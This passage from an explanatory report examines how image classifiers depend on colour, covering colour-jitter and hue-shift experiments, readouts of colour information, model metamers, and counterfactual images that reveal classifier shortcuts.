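| With colour jitter | 75.1% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 97.5% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| With colour exchanges | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |

The third row is directly relevant to Teare's explanation of the gold fish. Colour jitter reduced the bird network's reliance on colour, but the network still lost almost half of its correct answers on grey photographs. Knowing that a developer used colour jitter is therefore not enough to conclude that a classifier is colour-blind. Teare's classifier had different labels and perhaps stronger jitter, so it may have depended less on colour.

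The last row is more surprising because the bird network, after training with colour exchanges, did almost as well on wrong colours as on normal ones, but 26 percentage points worse on grey. It had learned to tolerate the kind of colour change used in its training, not to ignore colour in general, though it would have seemed nearly colour-blind on the wrong-colour test alone. Grey images were probably harder because they can lose differences between neighbouring areas that colour exchanges keep visible. A red patch on a green wing may become a green patch on a blue one, but in grey the patch and the wing can have the same brightness, and the patch disappears.

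### Shifting every hue

Exchanging the three values is an abrupt change. Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, in *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures* (2023), made gradual ones. Hue is a colour's position on a wheel of 360 degrees, with red at 0, yellow at 60 and green at 120. They turned the hue of ImageNet photographs in steps of 10 degrees and tested five networks. Averaged over all the shifts, relative performance fell as follows:

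| Network | Fall in relative performance |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.5% |
| VGG16 | 22.9% |
| ResNet18 | 21.4% |
| DenseNet161 | 14.3% |
| ResNet50 | 11.3% |

Performance fell most within the first 30 degrees of hue shift, which is enough to turn red into orange, and levelled off at around 80 degrees. Changes in saturation, the vividness of a colour, reduced performance by only 4.0% on average. Classifiers were less likely to change their answer if they had labelled the original photograph correctly. A poster by Mertens and colleagues reports that when the answer did change, the new label was often not the classifier's previous second choice.

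Two research groups disagree about the cause of such differences. Singh and colleagues attributed reliance on colour mainly to the data, because the four network designs they trained on each of their image collections behaved similarly. Mertens and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to colour was an inherent property of the design, because it changed little when they trained the same designs on different data, including ImageNet photographs repainted in other styles and a large collection of scenes.

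Both conclusions need qualification. The five networks tested by Mertens and colleagues all learned from ImageNet but still differed by a factor of almost four, so the data can't explain everything. But the design doesn't fix a network's stability under hue shifts, because retraining three of the networks with random changes of hue and saturation improved it by 19% for AlexNet, 13% for VGG16 and 12% for ResNet18, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The flower experiment by Singh and colleagues also shows how much a classifier's reliance on colour depends on what the labels require.

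### More shape does not mean less colour

Kihara and colleagues tested whether a network that uses shape needs colour less, with five versions of ResNet-34. The first learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, the second from these together with repainted ones, which encourage the use of shape, and the third from images with adversarial perturbations. The other two learned to imitate the scores of a "teacher" network, which had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness but not colour. One of these two also learned from the correct labels.

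The hue figures in the table are averages over ten positions on the colour wheel, including the original. The last column is the share of shape answers on images whose shape and texture conflict.

| Training | Normal | Grey | Average over hues | Shape answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 73.9% | 62.5% | 61.8% | 21% |
| Ordinary and repainted photographs | 72.2% | 62.5% | 62.3% | 43% |
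| Adversarial perturbations | 66.0% | 49.5% | 50.6% | 57% |
| Teacher and labels | 69.7% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 38% |
| Teacher only | 53.5% | 52.6% | 52.4% | 49% |

Training on repainted photographs doubled the share of answers based on shape but barely changed accuracy on grey images. The network trained on adversarial perturbations gave the most shape-based answers and also lost the most accuracy when colour was removed. Kihara and colleagues suggest that this training discourages a network from using fine texture and so makes it rely more on the remaining cues, including colour.

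That result could affect counterfactual methods such as DVCE, which rely partly on a classifier that resists adversarial perturbations. If such classifiers rely on colour more than standard ones do, they may introduce colour changes that weren't needed to change the standard classifier's prediction.

The network in the last row is the closest to colour-blind in any of these experiments, since it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in grey. However, it was right for only about half of the photographs even in colour, because its teacher was even less accurate. A network can rely less on colour and still be accurate. A student whose teacher had received only grey images reached 74.6% on normal photographs and 69.5% on grey ones. It did slightly better than the ordinary network in colour and much better without it, so most of the ordinary network's reliance on colour was unnecessary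 for its accuracy.

### How colour helps people

People use colour too, though measuring accuracy alone can miss this. Singh and colleagues describe experiments by James Tanaka and Lynn Presnell (1999), in which people named objects shown in the right colour, in a wrong colour or in grey. They were fastest with the right colour, slower with grey and slowest with a wrong colour. The benefit was clear for things with a typical colour, such as fruit, and small for things without one, such as aeroplanes.

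The order is the same as for the networks that Singh and colleagues trained on normal colours. The pattern across objects also resembles the one in VGG16, where many of the most affected classes were foods and many of the least affected were machines. The school bus was an exception, a machine with a typical colour that VGG16 depended on heavily. So whether an object has a predictable colour seems to matter more than whether it is natural or manufactured.

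The size of the effect is harder to compare between networks and people. Singh and colleagues note that networks lost far more accuracy than people do, but studies of people also measure response time, and someone may recognise a blue strawberry correctly after a slight delay. A network takes the same time over every image, so Singh and colleagues propose looking at its confidence instead. If its score for "strawberry" falls while its answer stays the same, colour has still had an effect, as it has when a person hesitates.

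### Newer image encoders

Few published experiments measure how colour affects the labels given by image encoders from 2025 and 2026. (An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other models can use.) Even the 2026 experiments by Kihara and colleagues use ResNet-34, a design from 2015. Several recent works study colour in encoders without testing labels. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026), for instance, compares the colour differences that people can see with those that 50 encoders register, and *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tests whether an object's usual colour can be recovered from an encoder given a grey photograph.

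Two other papers suggest that CLIP responds to colour only moderately. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, which learns from captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone, using the same network design and the same images. They reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, but DINO's embeddings responded more to colour and style, while CLIP's reflected categories more. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026), the embeddings of artworks and their grey copies had an average similarity of about 0.90, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The paper describes this as a small effect, but that is hard to judge without knowing how similar the embeddings of two different pictures of the same thing would be. Even a small change in an embedding can also change the label when two labels score almost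 equally.

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, did test labels, with an older version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50. They had it match each image to one of 37 fruit and vegetable names. It was right for 81.02% of ordinary photographs, but for only 51.25% of images they collected by searching the web for phrases such as "purple lemon". It tended to match a yellow aubergine to other yellow things, such as lemons, which suggests that the colour led it to the wrong label.

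Gare and colleagues attribute the whole fall of 30 percentage points to colour. But their second set also contains sketches and drawings, and its images are not recoloured copies of those in the first, so some of the fall may have other causes. Describing each fruit to CLIP by visual attributes as well as by name raised accuracy to 85.63% on the ordinary photographs and 55.09% on the unusual ones, but the gap remained as wide as before.

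## Does training on altered colours remove colour from the network?

Colour jitter made the bird and flower networks of Singh and colleagues less dependent on colour, but they still used it. The effect of jitter depends on which colour changes the developers choose, how strong those changes are, and whether they also include grey copies. A network can also stop using colour for its answers while its internal activity still contains information about colour.

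### What colour jitter does to a picture

*When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) describes colour jitter as random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, with one setting for the strength of all four. *Data Efficient Contrastive Learning in Histopathology using Active Sampling* (2023) explains that a program changes hue and saturation by first converting each pixel's red, green and blue values into hue, saturation and value (roughly, brightness). The table shows how the four changes affect one orange pixel, using invented settings.

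| Step | Setting | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 240, 150, 30 |
| Brightness | multiply all values by 0.8 | 192, 120, 24 |
| Contrast | move each value a fifth of the way to the image's average, here 100 | 174, 116, 39 |
| Saturation | halve it | 174, 145, 106 |
| Hue | turn it by 60 degrees | 135, 174, 106 |

The orange pixel is now dull green. The program applies the same settings to every pixel of the image, so outlines and markings remain, and it draws new settings the next time the image is used. Many developers add random greyscale, which turns some of the copies grey.

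A simplified goldfish score with two weights shows the effect of training on altered colours. One weight multiplies a colour feature, which is +1 for orange and −1 for blue, and the other multiplies a shape feature, which is +1 for a goldfish outline. When a goldfish scores too low, training adjusts each weight in proportion to its feature. An orange copy therefore raises both weights. A blue copy, still labelled "goldfish", raises the shape weight but lowers the colour weight. If orange and blue copies are equally common, the changes to the colour weight cancel out, while the shape weight grows with every copy.

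### Matching two crops of one picture

Strong colour jitter is most useful in training without labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, presented a method of this kind called SimCLR. A program takes two random crops of every photograph in a batch and trains the network to give similar outputs for crops of the same photograph and different outputs for crops of different ones. For each crop, the loss is

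−log(e^(s/τ) ÷ sum of e^(s′/τ))

where s is the similarity between the crop's output and that of its partner, s′ stands in turn for its similarity to every other crop in the batch, including the partner, and τ is a fixed number. The loss is small when the partner is much more similar than the rest.

A network could match two crops of the same photograph while learning very little about objects. Two crops of a photograph of a goldfish in a pond usually contain similar shades of orange and green, and few other photographs in the batch will have the same mixture. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that the distribution of pixel intensities was enough to tell images apart, and they suspected that networks would use this shortcut. Changing the colours of the two crops independently makes the shortcut unreliable.

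Colour jitter does not work well alone. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites SimCLR results in which a simple classifier trained on the network's output reached 56.3% accuracy when the network's training combined cropping with colour changes, but only 18.8% with colour changes alone. Without different crops, the two altered versions of an image have identical outlines, and the network can match them by position.

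The next table shows how the strength of the colour changes affected ImageNet accuracy for SimCLR and for the same network design trained with labels.

| Strength of colour changes | SimCLR | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |

Stronger colour changes helped SimCLR but slightly reduced the accuracy of the network trained with labels, although longer training recovered about half a point of the lost accuracy. Developers of ordinary classifiers, such as Teare's, therefore have less reason to use strong colour jitter.

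### How far the hue has to move

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish an orange fish, with a hue of 30 degrees on the colour wheel, from a blue one at 210 degrees. Jitter shifts the hue of each training image by a random amount, up to r degrees in either direction. If all shifts are equally likely and the two fish are equally common, the last column gives the highest accuracy a classifier can reach using only hue.

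| Largest shift (r) | Hues of the orange fish | Hues of the blue fish | Best accuracy from hue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36° | 354° to 66° | 174° to 246° | 100% |
| 72° | 318° to 102° | 138° to 282° | 100% |
| 120° | 270° to 150° | 90° to 330° | 75% |
| 180° | all | all | 50% |

With shifts of up to 36 or 72 degrees, the two ranges stay apart. The network has to treat red, orange and yellow alike, but it can still tell them from blue without error. The ranges begin to overlap at 90 degrees, and between 90 and 180 the best possible accuracy is 90 ÷ r, where r is the maximum shift in degrees. Hue becomes useless only at 180 degrees. A network "trained with colour jitter" may therefore have lost only fine distinctions of hue, or it may have no reason to use hue at all.

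Teare doesn't say whether the jitter used for his model included hue shifts, or how large any shifts were. We can't infer this from the model being an EfficientNet, because developers can train the same design with different augmentations. His explanation holds only if the jitter was strong enough to make colour a poor guide to the label.

A goldfish and a tiger shark also differ from the two fish in the example because the shark is grey, and shifting the hue of a grey pixel doesn't change it. Even with hue shifts of up to 180 degrees, the training images would include orange, green and violet goldfish but only grey sharks, so the network could still learn that vivid fish are goldfish and dull ones are sharks. Changing the saturation would blur this difference, but a program that does this by multiplication leaves a grey shark grey.

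Grey copies are a more direct remedy because they include grey goldfish with the correct label. But if a fifth of the copies are grey, a classifier that uses only vividness would still label 80% of the goldfish and all the sharks correctly, or 90% overall if the two are equally common. Shape would be a better guide because it works for every copy, but colour would still be useful. Ordinary jitter alone therefore probably could not have removed all reason to use colour for this pair of labels.

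### Jitter that imitates real light

If a network learns to discount colour, it should do worse on tasks where colour matters. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, tested this and proposed a gentler alternative. Standard jitter can turn a yellow flower blue, which no ordinary change of light would do. Their version changes colours only as real light sources would, in four steps:

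1. Choose a temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin at random, and use Planck's law to calculate the spectrum of the light that an ideal glowing object gives off at that temperature. Low temperatures give reddish light and high ones bluish light.
2. Convert the spectrum into a red, a green and a blue value.
3. Multiply the red, green and blue values of every pixel by those of the light.
4. Vary the brightness and contrast.

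Suppose a bluish light multiplies a pixel's red value by 0.8, green by 1 and blue by 1.3. An orange pixel (240, 150, 30) becomes (192, 150, 39), which is still orange. A network trained on images altered this way can learn to discount the colour of the light while still using the colour of the object.

Zini and colleagues trained networks without labels, mainly with SimSiam, which also matches two altered versions of each photograph. They then fixed the network's weights and trained a simple classifier on its output. In their first experiments, the networks learned from CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images of everyday things. The classifiers then had to label CIFAR-100 images and equally small pictures of 102 kinds of flower. "Standard jitter" here includes random greyscale.

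| Colour changes in training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Standard jitter | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Standard jitter without grey copies | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Planckian jitter | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| Standard and Planckian networks joined | 63.5% | 51.7% |

Standard jitter raised accuracy on everyday things by 18 percentage points and lowered it on flowers by more than six. Accuracy with Planckian jitter was almost 13 points higher than with standard jitter on flowers, but much lower on CIFAR-100. Zini and colleagues explain that standard jitter forces a network to match images by shape and texture, while a network trained with Planckian jitter can often match them by colour and so learns less about shape.

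The third row is the most relevant to Teare's explanation. Without grey copies, standard jitter still shifted hue and saturation, but it gave almost the same accuracy as no colour changes. This suggests that the grey copies contributed most of the effect that people attribute to colour jitter, and Teare doesn't mention any grey copies. It doesn't prove that the hue shifts had no effect, because two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features.

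Joining the two networks means placing their outputs side by side, so that the simple classifier receives 1,024 numbers instead of 512. The classifier did better on both tasks with the joined outputs than with those of either network alone. The same held for SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VicReg, three other methods of training without labels.

The results were more mixed when the researchers trained larger networks on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The last column of the next table is a control that joins two networks, both trained with standard jitter.

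| Task | Standard | Planckian | Standard and Planckian joined | Two standard joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species of bird | 54.5% | 56.3% | 60.7% | 56.2% |
| Fruit and vegetables | 67.6% | 65.8% | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| Textures | 71.4% | 77.4% | 80.5% | 73.5% |
| Social events | 59.9% | 60.0% | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Flowers | 93.2% | 90.3% | 94.0% | 93.1% |

Standard jitter was now better for flowers, and also for fruit and vegetables, where one would expect colour to help. Zini and colleagues suggest that larger photographs show so much of a petal's shape and texture that colour adds little. To test this, they shrank the flower photographs and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, the network trained with standard jitter classified 49% of them correctly, and the one trained with Planckian jitter 70%.

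The joined networks did best in every row, and the control shows that giving the simple classifier more numbers to work with explains only part of the gain. For fruit and vegetables, joining the two kinds of network gained seven points over standard jitter, while joining two standard networks gained only three. Each kind of training had therefore preserved information that the other had lost or made harder to use.

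The researchers also gave the flower classifiers grey photographs.

| Training | Flowers in colour | Flowers in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jitter | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Planckian jitter | 89.0% | 21.4% |

The best evidence for Teare's account comes from Zini and colleagues, whose network recognised flowers almost as well in grey as in colour after training with standard jitter. Augmentation can therefore bring a network close to colour-blindness even where colour is a good guide to the label. The flower network that Singh and colleagues trained with labels and colour jitter lost considerably more accuracy in grey. The grey copies in Zini and colleagues' training may explain some of the difference, since they prepared the network for this test.

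Some changes of colour still affected the network. When the researchers simulated differently coloured lights on photographs of birds, fruit and vegetables, its accuracy fell as the light moved away from white. The accuracy of a network trained with Planckian jitter instead was stable between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin.

Zini and colleagues also measured how much individual units in the last layer responded to colour. (A unit is one of the many small calculations in a layer, and its activity is the number it produces.) They took the image patches that activated each unit most, made grey versions, and calculated

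colour selectivity = 1 − (total activity for the grey patches ÷ total activity for the coloured patches)

A unit whose activity falls from 10 to 6 without colour has a selectivity of 0.4. The researchers counted units above 0.25 as highly selective for colour and units below 0.1 as practically colour-blind. Training with standard jitter left far fewer colour-sensitive units than the other kinds of training, but removing the grey copies increased the number considerably.

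### Held, used, or used only for some labels

If changing an object's colour doesn't change a classifier's answer, the network may have lost the colour information between the pixels and the scores. It may also have kept the information up to its last internal layer without using it for any label, or it may use colour for other labels but not for this one.

To find out whether a network holds information about colour, researchers can train a readout, a simple model that predicts the colour from the network's internal activity. A readout can succeed even if the information has no influence on the answers. Suppose that the last internal layer consists of two numbers, one for shape and one for colour, and that the goldfish score is

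score = 4 × shape + 0 × colour

A readout could recover the colour perfectly even if changing the colour did not change the classifier's score. Researchers train the readout's own weights to recover colour, and the classifier may give the same information no weight. Only a test that changes the colour and measures the scores shows whether the classifier uses colour.

| Case | Readout from the last internal layer | Scores when only colour changes |
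|---|---|---|
| Lost | fails | stay the same |
| Held but unused | succeeds | stay the same |
| Used for some labels | succeeds | change for those labels |

SimCLR, by Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, is an example of training with strong jitter. The network ends in a small extra part that the researchers use only for training and then remove. They trained readouts to tell whether the input had been a colour or a grey image, a task where always guessing "colour" would be right 80% of the time. The readouts were right for 99.3% of the images before the extra part and 97.4% after it, although the loss rewards the network for treating the two kinds of image alike. By contrast, when the researchers also rotated the training images at random, a readout of the rotation was right for 67.6% of the images before the extra part and 25.6% after it, where guessing gives 25%.

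So the network had kept some information about colour even where the pressure to discard it was greatest. But telling a colour image from a grey one is easy, and the result doesn't show whether the network still distinguished orange from blue.

The third case seems to be common in ordinary classifiers. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk compared the activity of units in VGG-19 for colour photographs and their grey copies. One unit in one of the last convolutional layers responded mainly to yellow buses, while most of the other units they examined responded to a colour whatever the object was. This fits the finding that VGG16, a close relative, recognised few wrongly coloured school buses but nearly all wrongly coloured tractors.

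They also report that about 7% of the units in each layer are sensitive to colour, but this figure depends heavily on their definition. They count a unit as sensitive if its response to colour is more than two standard deviations from zero, with the standard deviation calculated separately for each layer. If the responses followed a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about 5% of the units would pass this threshold however strong or weak the responses were. Their finding that average colour sensitivity falls towards the later layers is more informative because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

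### The colour of an apple, recovered from the answers

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, used a much more detailed readout. They trained a second network to reconstruct whole photographs from the activity of one layer of a network almost identical to AlexNet. Training minimised the average squared difference from the original pixels. Where the activity leaves several images possible, the reconstruction is therefore an average of them, and whatever the activity doesn't determine is blurred. Reconstructions from the last layers were blurry but had the right colours and roughly the right positions of objects.

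The researchers also rebuilt photographs from descriptions that contained no colour, and the second network often coloured the grass, trees and sky correctly because it had learned their usual colours. To rule this out as the reason for correct colours, they changed the hue of one photograph of a red apple to make a green and a blue version. The apple was otherwise the same, so its outline gave no clue to which version the network had received.

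The second network recovered the colour even from the classifier's last layer, whose 1,000 numbers determine the probabilities of the labels. It relied mostly on the smaller numbers. The reconstruction was still good when the five largest were set to zero, and the five largest alone contained much less of the information. This is plausible because a red and a green apple can have the same most likely label while the red one gets a slightly higher probability for "strawberry" and the green one for "cucumber".

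The apples differed only in hue, so hue must have changed the classifier's outputs. By the definition used here, the classifier relied on colour to some extent. Dosovitskiy and Brox add that colour can clearly be very important for classification. The case study covers one apple and an old network, but it shows that someone who records only the top label can miss effects of colour.

It also parallels Teare's experiment. In earlier work, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had reconstructed images by changing pixels step by step until the network's activity matched its activity for the original photograph. Their reconstructions from the later layers were sharper, but the colours were completely lost. The trained readout showed that those layers did contain information about colour, though someone who saw only Mahendran and Vedaldi's images might have concluded otherwise. An image search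 can therefore fail to show a colour that the network still registers.

### Colour categories in a network trained on objects

People divide the continuous range of hues into categories such as red, yellow and green. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* tested whether a classifier does something similar without training on colour names. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, replaced its output layer, and kept its other weights fixed. They trained the new layer on pictures of a single coloured word, with hues from a few narrow bands of the colour wheel, and then tested it on all hues.

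The network gave each hue between two training bands the label of one or the other, with a border somewhere between them. The researchers repeated the training many times, moving the bands slightly each time. The borders mostly stayed in place and divided the colour wheel into about seven regions, whereas they should have moved with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth circle. When ten people matched colours in a similar task, their borders largely agreed with the network's.

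The researchers then trained the same design on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. This network did not divide the hues in as human-like a way. Only the labels had changed, so the difference must come from them. The researchers conclude that the colour categories probably help in recognising objects. That inference is reasonable, and the comparison is stronger evidence that the network uses the categories than a successful readout alone. But the categories could also be a by-product of learning other features, and the experiment did not test whether the object labels change when a hue crosses a category border.

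### Reading yellow from a grey banana

A readout of colour can succeed even when the image has no colour. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected pictures of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas, and assigned each kind one of ten colours. They turned the pictures grey and evened out the distribution of brightness, so that brightness would reveal less about the original colour. They trained readouts on five image encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and tested the readouts on kinds of object they had not been trained on.

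The readouts predicted the typical colour correctly for 40% to 44% of the objects, depending on the encoder. Always predicting the most common colour would have been correct for 14%. Accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher with the original colour pictures.

The researchers checked whether traces of the colours in the original photographs had survived in the grey pictures by turning photographs of unusually coloured objects grey too. Readouts could recover an object's typical colour but not its unusual one, so the information must have come from what the encoder registered about the object, such as its texture or kind. A network's activity can therefore predict "yellow" for a grey banana, much as a person looking at a black-and-white photograph knows that bananas are yellow. The researchers warn that a readout's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information for its answers.

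A failed readout does not prove that the information is missing either. The researchers also tested encoders that had been built into two vision-language models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl. Readouts of an object's typical colour and of the kind of object were less accurate in these encoders than in the original ones. But accuracy largely recovered in later parts of the models, after the stage that passes image information to the language model. With a blank image instead, accuracy in these later parts stayed close to the level reached by always guessing the most common answer. The recovered information therefore depended on the picture, and had probably passed through the encoder in a form that a simple readout could not detect.

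### Pictures that only the network confuses

Doctors test for colour blindness by looking for colours that the person confuses but other people can tell apart, not by asking what the person knows about colours. Even people with normal colour vision confuse some pairs of physically different lights, called metamers, because both lights produce the same response in the light-sensitive cells of the eye.

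Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the equivalent in classifiers. They recorded one layer's activity in response to a natural photograph, then changed the pixels of a random-noise image step by step until it produced nearly the same activity. The later layers then also respond almost identically to the two images, and the network gives them the same label. They accepted an image only if it received the same label as the photograph and the two images' activity matched far more closely than that of random pairs of photographs.

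People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They easily recognised images matched at early layers, but did little better than guessing on images matched at the last layers of all ten networks in the main experiments. Many of these last-layer images looked like noise, although the networks still gave them the same labels they had given the photographs. Networks trained without labels, including SimCLR, gave similar results. Training on repainted photographs did not make the images easier to recognise. Training on adversarial perturbations did, but the images were still harder to recognise than photographs.

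Model metamers give more direct evidence of what a network ignores than counterfactual images do. A colour may stay the same in a counterfactual image only because it didn't need to change. A metamer looks visibly different from the original image, and the network responds to both in almost the same way. But metamers differ from the originals in colour, outline and texture at once, so they don't show whether a network ignores colour in particular.

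The same method could test Teare's claim if the search changed only hue. A program would start from the photograph of the goldfish and change the fish's hue as much as possible while keeping its brightness, its outline and the network's activity the same. If a blue goldfish and the gold one produced the same activity in a late layer, none of the labels could depend on that difference in colour, and the network would be confusing two pictures that people can tell apart. Feather and colleagues did not restrict their search to hue.

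## What other unexpected features have counterfactual images exposed?

An unexpected change in a counterfactual image has three likely explanations. The classifier may rely on a shortcut, the change may be an artefact of the edit with little bearing on the classifier, or the feature may be a real sign of the label that people had overlooked. The image alone is rarely enough to tell which is right, so the cases below are only as convincing as the checks researchers made afterwards.

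### Hair colour and eye colour

In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues trained a VGG16 network to sort celebrity photographs from CelebA into three classes: dark-haired men, dark-haired women and blonde women. CelebA had too few blond men for a fourth class. The network reached 95% accuracy, and one would expect it to tell the two groups of women apart by their hair.

To find out, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would bring a photograph to the border between the two labels for women. They searched through a generator's internal numbers, z, starting from the numbers z₀ that reproduce the original photograph:

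minimise (distance between z and z₀)², subject to

- equal probabilities for "blonde woman" and "dark-haired woman"
- a lower probability for "dark-haired man" than for either of them

An earlier method, xGEMs, lacked the last condition, and its altered faces looked more like men, with changes spread over most of the face. With the condition, the main change was in the eyes. Feghahati and colleagues concluded that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour.

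They checked this by lightening the eyes of a dark-haired woman by hand. The probability of "blonde woman" rose and that of "dark-haired woman" fell, as their method had predicted and xGEMs had not. But the effect was small. In their plots, the probability of dark hair stays between 91% and 94% and that of blonde hair between 4% and 8%, so the label didn't change, although the researchers write that it did. They also don't report recolouring the hair alone, which might have had a much larger effect. Eye colour was probably one of the network's shortcuts, but the experiment doesn't show that the network ignored hair.

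The finding is unlikely to be an artefact of one generator, because a second generator, trained on a different collection of faces, also changed the eyes. In another experiment, Feghahati and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits without any 8s, then gradually added some, saving versions that recognised 0%, 30%, 60% and 99% of the 8s. They used the same generator with each version to alter other digits towards "8", and the changes became more appropriate as the classifier improved. Since only the classifier varied, the difference must have come from it. This partly answers Teare's objection that nobody can tell what a generator contributes.

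The clearest result came from a test in which researchers planted a shortcut by putting a small grey square in the top left corner of every 8 in the training images. The resulting network recognised only 5% of ordinary 8s, and when every test image had the square, it labelled 77% of the other digits as 8. The counterfactual images for "8" gained a grey square in that corner, while three other explanation methods failed to reveal the shortcut.

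Counterfactual images can also reveal differences between classifiers with the same accuracy. On small pictures of clothing, a ResNet101 and a VGG16 were both right 92% of the time. The search added one sleeve to a pair of trousers to reach ResNet101's border with "coat", but two to reach VGG16's.

### A smile classifier and make-up

In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet18 on CelebA faces to recognise smiles. Heat maps for five faces mostly highlighted the mouth, as expected. The researchers then edited the faces, using a generator to mix in features from other faces while trying to keep the expression the same.

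Closing an open mouth barely lowered the smile score of two faces. Make-up turned an uncertain answer into a confident "smiling" for one face, raised the score of another by less, and lowered that of a third. Darker skin moved two faces towards "not smiling", though in one of these the hair was darker too. Brighter skin and lighting together raised the smile score of a third face. Skin tone made little difference for the remaining two.

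Kirchler and colleagues suggest that the effect of make-up may come from the training photographs, in which female celebrities at public events are more likely than others both to wear make-up and to smile, which would make make-up a shortcut. But the evidence is thin, with only five faces and no statistics. The edits were also imperfect, since darkening one woman's skin and hair enlarged her eyes, and the researchers could not always separate skin tone from lighting.

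They also tried an automatic edit, which moved each face in a direction that a program had learned from photographs labelled for make-up. This edit also changed the face's shape and expression, so nobody could attribute a change in the smile score to make-up alone. Averaging over thousands of faces would not solve the problem if make-up and expression changed together in most of them.

A classifier's reliance on colour can depend on its set of labels, as two flower classifiers showed. One distinguished oxeye daisies, which are white with a yellow centre, from Californian poppies. Colour seemed to matter most, but the classifier still labelled a poppy-shaped flower in daisy colours "poppy" with moderate confidence. The other distinguished sunflowers from black-eyed Susans, both of which have yellow petals. The shade of yellow hardly affected its answer, but a slightly smaller, darker centre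 changed the label from "sunflower" to "black-eyed Susan".

### Can people recognise what changed?

Someone has to name what changed in a counterfactual image, and different viewers may name different things. The Google researchers who developed StylEx tested this with a user study. StylEx trains a generator together with the classifier and then alters one attribute at a time. The researchers applied it to several classifiers, including one for cats and dogs, where the attributes included pupil width.

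Participants watched two animations of the same attribute changing, then had to pick which of two more animations showed that attribute. Guessing would be right half the time. The table compares StylEx with an earlier way of choosing attributes, which used a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | StylEx | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 93.3% | 65.0% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% |
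| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Healthy or diseased leaf | 91.6% | 91.0% |

The last row shows why this study can't show that the classifier relies on an attribute. People recognised the earlier method's leaf attributes almost as well as StylEx's, but those attributes had little effect on the classifier's scores. For StylEx, the evidence of reliance comes from running the classifier on the altered images. In one example, changing each of three leaf attributes separately had a modest effect, and changing all three changed the classifier's answer.

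A replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the method from the published description because the training code was missing. Its study with 54 people supported the original claims, though it found the attributes identifiable only "to a certain degree". The altered images became less realistic as more attributes changed. The replication used much smaller images of lower quality, so its figures are not directly comparable with the originals. It supports the claim that people can recognise StylEx's attributes, but it did not test whether features such as pupils affect other cat and dog classifiers.

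### Counting over a whole collection

A handful of striking images may not be typical. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, therefore count how often changing each kind of region changes the answer. One program divides every image into named regions, such as "rock" or "person". Another alters one region at a time, by blurring, recolouring or repainting it, and the classifier labels the result. The count for a name is

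CoF(name) = number of regions with that name whose alteration changes the answer

The researchers first tried this on handwritten digits with a different background colour for each digit. Changing the background to the next digit's colour always changed the classifier's answer, whatever the digit, so the classifier was using colour as a shortcut.

Their next classifier recognised six actions in photographs. In the training images, people always climbed on natural rock, while the test images included indoor climbing walls. The classifier was right for 99.4% of the training images and 21.4% of the test images. Guessing among six equally common actions would be right about 17% of the time. Of the changes that altered the classifier's answer for climbing photographs, 46.2% blurred rocks and 11.7% blurred trees. The low accuracy on new backgrounds supports the view that the classifier used rock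 as a shortcut, although a network can also fail on new images because it has memorised the old ones.

Counts like these favour regions that appear in most photographs. To show this, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs in a collection of horses and zebras. Removing the watermark changed the classifier's answer for only 1.2% of all images, compared with 5.3% for blurring trees. When they counted only the images that contained each region, the watermark came first at 24.5%, ahead of trees at 16.3%.

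Even with the second measure, the researchers would not have identified the watermark without already knowing about it. Banners, which nobody had planted, scored 23.8%. The percentages also partly compare two kinds of edit, because the researchers repainted the watermarks but blurred most other regions.

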